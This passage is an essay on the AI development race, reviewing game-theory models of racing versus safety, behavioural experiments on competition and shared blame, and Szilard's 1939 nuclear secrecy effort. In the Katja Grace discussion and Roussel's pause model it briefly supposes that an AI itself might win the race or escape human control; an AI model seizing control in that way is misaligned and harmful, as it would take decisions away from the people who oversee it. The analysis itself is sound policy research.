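More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities are random, the average gap between the best two teams is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 per cent. Less hostile teams mind losing less, so they have less reason to cut corners on safety. If each team thought a rival's safe victory half as good as its own, the leader in the example could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 per cent.

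This race is more dangerous when the teams know how capable each of them is. Two hostile teams that know no one's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If they learn both capabilities before choosing, the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent, because a team with a narrow lead has to cut safety to keep it.

The teams could reduce the danger themselves by making it less painful to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* proposes sharing the winner's profits. If the winner had to give the loser a quarter of the prize, a leader that was 0.3 ahead could raise its safety level to 0.45, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 55 per cent.

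Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019) took a less formal approach in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other to do so, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, lose little by cooperating alone, gain little by exploiting a rival's caution, and lose a lot when nobody cooperates. Apart from trust, these conditions correspond to the four payoffs in the opening section's tables. People outside the companies can change some of them. For example, if a hospital buys only from developers with thorough safety tests, a company loses less by being careful when its rivals are not.

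### Racing towards something not worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In their model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

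When there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

A firm can have reason to join a race even when winning has a negative expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that two firms are already racing to build AGI, that a safe victory is worth 10 to the winner, and that there is a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −30 to every firm. The expected value of winning is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. A third firm that stays out can expect −9, because the catastrophe would affect it too. With a one-in-three chance of winning, it can expect about −6.7 if it joins, so it does.

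But this calculation assumes that the third firm adds no danger. If its entry raised the chance of catastrophe above 37 per cent, the firm would do better to stay out. A firm that uses Dziuda's reasoning to defend itself is therefore claiming that it adds little danger, which is hard to believe of a firm that sets the pace.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion, that the risk of a shared disaster does not deter either side from racing. The disaster would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so it cancels out when each side compares racing with waiting, and only the fear of coming second remains. A penalty that fell only on the developer at fault would not cancel out, which is a good argument for making developers liable for accidents. However, no court could enforce that liability after an accident that killed everyone.

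Governments could also change the number of firms, but having fewer firms is safer only under some assumptions. An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises with only two players, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. One likely reason is that each new player reduces the others' chances of winning, while they still stand to lose everything. Since the same economist helped to produce both results, a government shouldn't merge AI companies on the strength of either.

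In the 2026 model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can improve safety because firms can use them to increase both safety and speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The remaining firms would have reason to favor this policy, so someone else should assess it.

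Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from credibly promising to go slower, because a convincing commitment to more safety gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. Because common rules relieve firms of pressure from their rivals, even a selfish firm may sincerely want regulation. A company that asks for rules while it races isn't necessarily hypocritical, though it should be willing to accept rules that burden it.

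### Watching a rival and responding

Real developers can watch each other and change speed, and Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in a model of two firms. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that research. The firms can race at full speed, pause, or keep pace with safety research.

Suppose that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20 per cent a year, while its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 10 per cent. Safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 per cent a year, compared with about 5 per cent if both slow to the speed of safety. Racing therefore adds about 5 percentage points to each firm's annual profit growth, but it also creates a yearly risk of disaster. For simplicity, assume this risk is the same however far AI is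 ahead of safety.

| Yearly risk when AI is ahead of safety | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing |

The upper limit is 10 per cent because a firm that slows to the pace of safety while its rival races loses half of the 20 per cent growth from its own progress. Above that limit, avoiding the danger for a while is worth more than the lost growth.

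Faster safety research lowers both limits. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the limits would fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent. At a yearly risk of 6 per cent, firms that could have settled into either racing or pacing could then settle only into pacing. People who control neither firm can therefore change the race by funding safety research.

However, pacing may not be possible from every starting point. If AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would require giving up too much and the danger would continue during the wait. A developer that plans to slow down once the risk is clearer may find that slowing down has become less attractive by then.

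Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing may last only if the delay before the rival responds is short.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms, each of which can stop but not restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop before the danger passes a certain point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain.

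Trust matters as well, because a firm may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, both firms race to disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or never. Better monitoring can do harm at this level of trust, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Monitoring helps once it is fast enough. An inspection scheme that reports a pause months late might therefore be worse than a quick one or none at all.

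Knowledge helps in these models but was dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams learn how close the race is but have no chance to respond to each other's caution. Disclosure is more likely to help if it also shows rivals when a developer slows down and gives them time to do the same.

### When a state would rather pause

Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a loss of control would have to be for two states to pause. A state that pauses can still develop superintelligence, but more slowly and safely. A state that races is more likely to win but accepts the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe mentioned in the opening section. A safe victory has a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −*C*.

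Suppose that the states are equally capable and that the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent in one setting of the model. Racing is then worth about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), where *C* is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe victory is. This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6, so each state then does better to pause if the other does. A state would pause even while its rival races only if *C* were at least about 8.9.

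Their formulas give different thresholds when losing is less costly or the technology is more uncertain:

| Two equally capable states | *C* at which each pauses if its rival does | *C* at which each pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 30% of the value of winning, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

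Uncertainty helps because it makes a racing state less sure that extra speed will bring victory. The second row suggests that a leading state could make a pause more attractive by promising to share the benefits of AI.

A large lead creates a different problem, because the two states become willing to pause at different values of *C*. Suppose one state has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both are careful, and the loser gets nothing. Once *C* reaches about 1, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, but the follower won't pause until *C* reaches about 3.7. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader can't claim that the race forces it to hurry, and the follower would need some other inducement to stop.

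The evidence that real states have reached these thresholds is weak. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control, but these don't show how a government weighs such a loss against victory. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still think racing is worth the risk, and that a lack of trust could prevent a pause even if both states wanted one.

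### Why winning might be self-defeating

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that people use to justify racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. They try to show that together these assumptions imply that racing is dangerous.

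If winning a technology race would give the leader a decisive advantage, a rival has good reason to attack the leader's project before it succeeds. A rival that didn't understand the stakes might not attack, but it wouldn't be racing either. The leader could try to work in secret, but such a large project is hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be too close to leave time for safety. If the rival can steal the technology instead, the leader loses its lead, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

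A decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match gradual progress. A sudden jump leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. An American victory might therefore destroy American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

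To illustrate the resulting assurance game, Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if it is more than 11 per cent confident that its rival will too. This threshold is far below the 80 per cent in the earlier assurance game, and imperfect inspections might well provide enough confidence to meet it. But it depends on treating holding back alone as only slightly worse than a mutual race. If a government rated holding back alone at −100, it would need about 93 per cent confidence.

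The argument therefore depends heavily on whether states could verify compliance with an agreement. Katzke and Futerman admit that arms control rarely works for technologies with many civilian uses, because inspectors would have to see too much. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to identify, since it would need enormous data centres, but this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many small sites. By contrast, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

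Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours an American lead, thinks any agreement in a close race would be very unstable, because each side would be tempted to break it first if a few months' lead could be permanent. This objection is serious for a treaty signed at the last moment, but much less so if states agree early, while a violation would take years to pay off and inspectors would have time to notice it.

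### Whether AI is really a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, models a race in which a side that builds superintelligence alone either wins or destroys everyone, and nothing changes if nobody builds it. Building alone stops being attractive once the chance of doom passes a threshold, which is 10 per cent if doom would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1 per cent if it would be 99 times as bad. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it.

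How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how confident each side must be that its rival will hold back before holding back itself. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 per cent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, each side must be 44 per cent confident. If losing is five times as bad, each must be 71 per cent confident.

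According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. Anyone who believes this, and thinks extinction would be far more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, can't consistently describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A leader could reply that their own interests are unusual because, as a commenter on the post observes, fast progress might let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. But wanting to live longer is a poor justification for risking everyone else's life.

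Katja Grace has questioned the arms-race comparison for years. In Time in 2023, she pointed out that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the shore by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because another might sprint less carefully. Whether sprinting makes sense depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one person's care protects the rest, and how bad it would be to arrive second.

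Grace's 2026 Trojan horse comparison raises the same doubt. Neither the comparison nor the models can prove that slowing down is in every developer's interest, but a developer that justifies endangering other people by saying it has to race should have to show that racing is its best move.

Participants in the same race are probably playing different games. A company that thinks the danger is small, or that cares only about next year's profits, may be in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that takes extinction seriously is more likely to be in an assurance game. Participants can also move from one game to the other as they learn more about the danger, even if the technology doesn't change.

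### What the models imply about "the structure forces me"

Whether a participant can truthfully say this depends partly on what its own interests favour:

| What its interests favour | Does the structure force it to race? | What it ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back, whatever its rivals do | No | Hold back |
| Holding back if its rivals do | No, though it may have good reason to fear that they won't | Find out what they will do, and show them that it is willing |
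| Racing, whatever its rivals do | It faces real pressure, but may still have a choice | Try to change the payoffs |

In the last case, a developer can act on its duty to change the race by offering to share its profits, supporting liability for accidents, funding safety research or asking for a penalty on anyone who breaks a common limit. If it opposes all of these without proposing anything better, it helps maintain the pressure that it cites as its excuse.

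A developer under pressure to race may still have a choice. An outcome is an equilibrium if no player would gain by changing course alone, even if doing so would lose them very little. In one example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits if it slowed down until its rival caught up and then raced again, compared with 0.3448 if it never slowed down. It therefore keeps racing to avoid a loss of about 1.5 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh chose these numbers as an illustration, and a real developer might lose far more. But it should be able to give a rough estimate of the loss, because 1.5 per cent would be a very poor reason to endanger other people.

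Developers have reasons to move fast even without rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for future rewards, the danger that a developer's speed creates for others, and the contest itself. Only the contest requires a rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a monopolist would take some risk of disaster for profit. Competition can therefore excuse at most the extra speed it causes, and a developer that would have been reckless without rivals cannot claim that excuse.

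### What the models leave out

Most of these models have only two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes had little chance of reaching the frontier, but if a small project could reach it by ignoring safety, a pause between the two leaders might not be enough.

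The models also treat each company or state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government faces a presidential election every four years, so a policy that is good for the country may be bad for the party in power. Likewise, a chief executive might lose their job this year over a pause that would benefit the company in ten years. In such cases the pressure to race comes partly from inside the company or state, and voters or a board of directors could reduce it without help from a foreign rival.

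Like the two payoff tables, the models omit people outside the race. Grace observed in Time that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a great deal to the two companies' researchers and investors.

The models assume that participants are selfish, which makes them useful for finding out what it would take to restrain a selfish company. But people who run companies can care about strangers, so a model of selfish companies can't show that these people were unable to act differently.

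## Experiments on competition, shared blame and conditional cooperation

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people behave worse when they compete or share a decision, and whether observers then blame them less. Neither kind of experiment can show whether people in these situations deserve less blame, because most people might give in to pressure they ought to resist, and observers might be too forgiving.

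### Mice, money and markets

The best-known experiment on competition and moral conduct is "Morals and Markets", which the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in 2013. They offered people in Bonn money to let a healthy laboratory mouse be gassed. Some decided alone whether to take €10 or save the mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal.

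Falk and Szech's experiment had 787 participants, according to Breyer and Weimann's *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014). Of those who decided alone, 45.9 per cent let a mouse die for €10 or less, compared with 72.2 per cent in the two-person market. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports 124 people in the solitary condition and 72 in the two-person market, but Falk and Szech counted only the sellers in the market, so the 72.2 per cent is based on just 36 people.

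Breyer and Weimann draw the opposite conclusion from the result. They consider the individual choice more typical of a market, because a shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate takes the price as given, as did the participants who decided alone. They also prefer to measure the share of mice killed rather than the share of people willing to have one killed. On that measure the two settings hardly differ, at 45.9 per cent in one and 47.7 per cent in the other.

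But a deal in the market needed two people. Falk and Szech argued that if bargaining had left people's values unchanged, only about 21 per cent of pairs (0.459 × 0.459) would have let the mouse die. Breyer and Weimann reply that someone who wanted €15 could still have struck a deal with someone who would take €5, so the right figure is higher than 21 per cent, though they don't calculate it. Willingness also matters when judging people's conduct, since a seller who offers to let a mouse die but finds no buyer has still shown what they would do.

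In *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, Luetge and Rusch (2013) objected that a market's moral effects depend mostly on the rules around it, and that the experiment doesn't identify an alternative that would do better. Falk and Szech replied that they were studying harm to third parties, not criticizing market economies as such. They suggested that trading might weaken people's restraint for three reasons: traders see what others are willing to do, they can share the guilt, and each can think that somebody else would make the deal anyway. All three could apply to rival developers.

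In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) reproduced the gap between Falk and Szech's traders and solitary participants, but found that repetition caused it, not the market. Falk and Szech's traders had played ten rounds, while their solitary participants chose once, so Bartling and colleagues varied the market and the number of rounds separately. They recruited 666 students in Zurich, most of whom could take part of 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters give 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained in a market and some didn't, with either one round or ten in each case.

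One possible reason is that Falk and Szech used the lowest price each seller accepted or asked for in any of the ten rounds, so a single lapse was enough to count as willing. This offers little reassurance about technology races, because developers also face the same decision repeatedly, and a company that runs safety tests on nine releases but skips them on the tenth has still released an untested model.

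### Forty-five experiments on one question

For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, so that the findings would not rely on a single design. They ran 45 of the designs online with 18,123 randomly assigned participants. In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10p for each correct answer they claimed. The competitive version added a 70p bonus for claiming more correct answers than a randomly chosen rival. In another design, people did a task either in competition for a £10 prize or with no prize, and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

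Across all the designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the competitive condition would behave worse than one from the control condition about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

Results also varied between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.17. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams rated most highly showed no clear effect.

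The small average effect may hide a difference between winners and losers. A team writing in The Conversation (2023) reported that the losers of its number-guessing contest became more dishonest, by about a third of a standard deviation, while the winners didn't change. The team found this by exploring its data afterwards, and nobody had yet replicated it. If the finding holds up, the participant most likely to cut corners in a race is one that has just fallen behind.

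### When no single refusal would help

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) directly tested the excuse from replaceability, which is that somebody else would do it anyway. They had 124 people, mostly students, choose alone between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. Another 128 chose in groups of eight, simultaneously and without knowing the others' choices. In these groups, each person who agreed to the killing got €10, and all eight mice died if even one person agreed.

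When deciding alone, 46.0 per cent of people agreed, compared with 58.6 per cent in the groups. Every mouse in all 16 groups died. People were more likely to agree if they thought that refusing was unlikely to save the mice, but 17.9 per cent of those who were certain that refusing would achieve nothing still refused.

Falk and colleagues then ran a version with 481 new participants, who could take €10 or have €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups of eight, the charity got €120 if everyone gave up their €10, and nothing otherwise. In some groups, members decided at the same time, and in others they decided in turn, knowing what earlier members had done. Most participants then faced the same choice a second time.

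| How people decided | Took the €10, first time | Took the €10, second time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.7% | Almost unchanged |
| In a group, all at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In a group, in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| In turn, first members only | 43.3% | 76.7% |

Groups became more selfish with experience, but people who decided alone hardly changed. When people decided in turn, the first selfish choice had the most influence on those who decided later. In the first round, about 95 per cent of people took the money if someone before them had already done so, compared with about 32 per cent if nobody had. The first developer to drop a safety practice may similarly give the others an excuse, which is a reason to blame it more than those that follow.

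In the groups whose members decided at the same time, at least two people always took the money, so no one could have saved a donation by choosing differently. Each of them could truthfully say that their own choice made no difference. Yet in the first round they together gained €700 and cost the charity €1,800. This result fits Thompson's objection that the excuse clears everyone of blame.

Any one person in these groups could cause the harm, so one person's refusal was very unlikely to prevent it. If the harm had required all eight to agree, one refusal would have prevented it. Falk and colleagues didn't test that rule, but their findings suggest that people would refuse more often under it. This supports giving each of several inspectors the power to stop a release.

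Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found that the excuse made people more selfish only when no social norm condemned the selfish choice. This is hard to reconcile with the mouse experiment, since most people presumably think it wrong to kill a mouse for money. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, a widely shared norm against releasing untested models could weaken the excuse even before there is a law.

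### Whom observers blame

In "Shifting the Blame", Bartling and Fischbacher studied people who hand a decision to someone else. One player could divide money fairly, divide it unfairly, or pass the choice to a second player. Anyone who lost out could then punish either of them. When the second player chose the unfair division, the people who lost out mainly punished that player rather than the one who had passed on the choice.

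Governments that leave safety to companies, and companies that leave testing to contractors, might escape public anger in the same way. Whether they deserve to depends on what they knew. A company that hires an evaluator because the evaluator passes everything has chosen the result almost as surely as if it had run the test itself.

Ro'i Zultan, Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado asked people how much to blame each member of a team that had failed. The blame depended on how easily that member could have changed the result. Participants blamed a member more for failing if a teammate's success was useless without that member's part, and less if a teammate's success had already made up for the failure. These judgments are close to Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility.

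The public may therefore blame each developer less as more of them race, but the example in which a third racer seems to clear the other two of blame is a good reason to think the public would be wrong to do so. People may also judge rival developers more harshly than members of a team, since rivals mostly don't share a goal.

People who could say that someone else would have done the same thing sometimes reject that excuse. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses. He said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, but that this didn't excuse him.

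The mouse experiment helps show how much of the bad conduct the setting explains, which is one part of the question of deserved blame. If everyone who would have agreed alone also agreed in a group, the group setting accounts for 12.6 of the 58.6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the people who agreed. The rest would have let a mouse die even alone, so they can't blame the setting for what they did.

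The people whom the group did sway have a better case for leniency, because many ordinary people evidently find this excuse tempting. But 41.4 per cent of those in the groups refused, so refusing was possible. Students who must decide in one sitting also deserve more leniency than an executive with months to think and safety researchers to consult.

### How many people cooperate if others do

In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr measured how common conditional cooperation is. Each member of a small group could keep some money or put it into a fund that benefited everyone. Participants also said how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. About half gave more when others gave more. About a third gave nothing, whatever the others did.

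If developers were like these people, and a third of them would never cooperate, the chance that everyone in a randomly picked group was open to cooperating would be about 44 per cent for two developers and about 13 per cent for five. A voluntary pause that needs everyone to join would then usually fail, even though most developers might be willing. The willing developers would need either a rule that binds the unwilling ones or a plan that works without their cooperation.

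The method also suggests a way to test a developer's claim that it would slow down if its rivals did. Fischbacher and his co-authors had people state in advance what they would do in each case, and those answers could determine what they were paid. Developers could give a regulator binding statements of how far they would slow down for each level of restraint by their rivals. The regulator could then apply the strictest limits that all the statements allowed.

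People may also fail to cooperate because they don't know where the danger begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this in 2012 with groups that had to contribute enough money to prevent a simulated climate catastrophe. The groups usually succeeded when they knew the exact amount needed, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only a range. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made much less difference.

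Suppose ten people each lose €20 if their group contributes too little. If they know that the group needs €50 and nine of them have given €5 each, the tenth can save €20 by giving €5. Contributing is in that person's own interest when the others contribute, which makes this an assurance game. Now suppose that the amount needed is equally likely to be anything from zero to €100. Each euro given then cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because that reduction is worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the giver.

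Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become uncontrollable, so a race to build it looks more like the second case. Scientists may not be able to find the threshold in time, but governments could set one by agreeing on a limit and penalising anyone who crosses it. The limit could be a poor guess at where the danger begins and still tell each participant exactly what it has to do. (In Roussel and colleagues' model, uncertainty made a pause easier, but there the states were unsure whether extra speed would bring victory.)

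### An AI race with human players

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closest to a technology race. Pairs of people recruited online played rival companies, and the main analysis covers 338 of them. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at a random point. Whoever was ahead won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had played unsafely might lose everything. The risk rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

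From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a player's taste for gambling would predict unsafe choices, but neither prediction held. The comparison with the 10 per cent group is less reliable, because the researchers added that group later and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group whose maximum risk was 60 per cent.

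When the maximum risk of losing everything was 90 per cent, a winner who played unsafely 56 per cent of the time had about an even chance of doing so. Players still had a reason to take risks, because the rules strongly rewarded being slightly less careful than one's rival. In a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, a single unsafe move won the whole prize and carried only a 10 per cent risk. That move was worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for each player if both stayed safe. Real developers may face a similar temptation to drop one test when a rival has dropped none.

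Players seem to have responded to each other. In an exploratory analysis, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were roughly twice as high after a rival's unsafe move. In the preregistered model, the link was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. If both players had been safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to repeat it than those behind.

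The experiment also can't establish that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. An unsafe move risked only the player's own winnings. Someone who gambles with their own £2 may be unwilling to gamble with a stranger's life, so the results are a poor guide to how much danger people would impose on others.

### From students to companies and states

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or people who answer online surveys, and they played for small sums, with a bonus of at most £5 in the AI race. A developer could gain billions, which makes racing more tempting, but it could also lose its reputation or face a lawsuit, while the students were anonymous. It isn't obvious whether the heads of companies would behave better or worse than the participants did.

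Companies also decide differently from individuals. A release may need approval from engineers, lawyers and a board. Any of them might catch a mistake, but each might also assume that someone else would, as in the groups of eight. Breyer and Weimann point out that groups and individuals behave differently in other experiments too. The people who lead frontier developers may also be unusually competitive, since they chose this work and rose to the top of it.

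A frontier developer usually has less reason than the students to think that its choice makes no difference. One student's refusal almost never saved the mice, but a developer that withdraws can lower the total risk if nobody takes its place. The excuse swayed some of the students, but it should be less persuasive to an executive who thinks about it carefully.

States differ even more from the students in these studies, who did not fear an invasion, answer to voters or have to guess what a foreign army was building. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups faced something like a negotiation between countries, but each player risked only their own money, while a president may risk other people's lives.

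The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to companies or states. Huber and colleagues calculate that a random one of their 45 designs could easily have suggested anything from a fairly large harmful effect of competition to a moderate beneficial one, and the AI race experiment has so far used only one design. The finding that people restrain themselves less when they think their restraint won't matter has more support, because Falk and colleagues found it both in experiments involving mice and in experiments involving charity. The best test of developers' behavior would use their own records to see whether they shorten safety tests after a rival announces a release.

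## Earlier arms races: who held back and what followed

Physicists and governments in earlier arms races also had to decide whether to hold back without knowing what their rivals would do. They had far more at stake than students playing for a few pounds, so their decisions may be a better guide to technology races. But the well-known cases are few, and people remember them partly because of how they turned out. Most involve states, which, unlike companies, have no shareholders and don't lose customers to rivals. Every outcome also had other causes. The cases can therefore show that an outcome is possible, but not how often to expect it.

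### Szilard and the French physicists

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, before anyone knew how to make them. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). Leading British physicists were unimpressed. The nuclear reactions he was considering would not have worked, and because he had taken out a patent, they suspected he wanted money.

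In January 1939, Szilard learned that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep any such finding from the Germans. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi put the chance at 10 per cent, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

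By mid-March, the Columbia physicists had found that splitting uranium does release neutrons. Fermi thought scientific morality required them to publish, but he agreed to a delay when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Then they learned that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had just published the same discovery. Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie in February, but only to say that he might cable later with a proposal. When no cable came, the French assumed he had dropped the idea.

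Nobody had yet published the most important number, how many neutrons each split nucleus releases. On 31 March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and another American laboratory promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the secret but went along with it.

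The French refused. They believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, since as far as they knew only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it. They might also lose credit and funding for their research on nuclear power if others published first. An inaccurate American news report also made them think that the main facts were already public. On 22 April, they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began official research, and it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

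One small team had refused a plan that most of the others had accepted. It had some excuse, because Fermi had written to Paris in February about his own experiments without mentioning secrecy. But the French could have asked him whether he supported the plan, and the cable had told them that the Americans were already withholding papers. They also overestimated how replaceable they were, assuming that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem. Weart thinks that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, but there was at least one more. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, the Polish physicist recalls finding the neutrons himself in Poland in 1939. Szilard's plan left Poland out, so the secret might have escaped even if the French had agreed.

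Szilard wanted to keep withholding results even after Joliot-Curie refused to. He argued that Joliot-Curie would have to change his mind, because the Americans could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. Nobody tested this, because George Pegram, who had to decide for Columbia, chose to publish. Pegram did so partly because he had heard that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results, although that physicist had promised Szilard to keep them secret. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, attributes the collapse of the secrecy effort to Joliot-Curie's refusal, but Columbia also decided not to withhold its results alone.

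Secrecy worked better in 1940. Pegram persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. That summer, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee held back the sensitive ones, and Breit expected them to be published later with their original dates so that their authors would keep the credit. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists whose careers might suffer. Breit succeeded partly because he had an official position and wrote to the editors as France was falling to Germany.

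*New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of its research, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard was also trying to speed up his own side, and drafted Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. The next year, Einstein warned the government that Szilard would publish a paper on how to build a reactor unless it took an interest in the work. Keeping secrets from a rival is therefore a limited kind of restraint, since the side keeping them can still race ahead.

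### Fixed ratios for battleships

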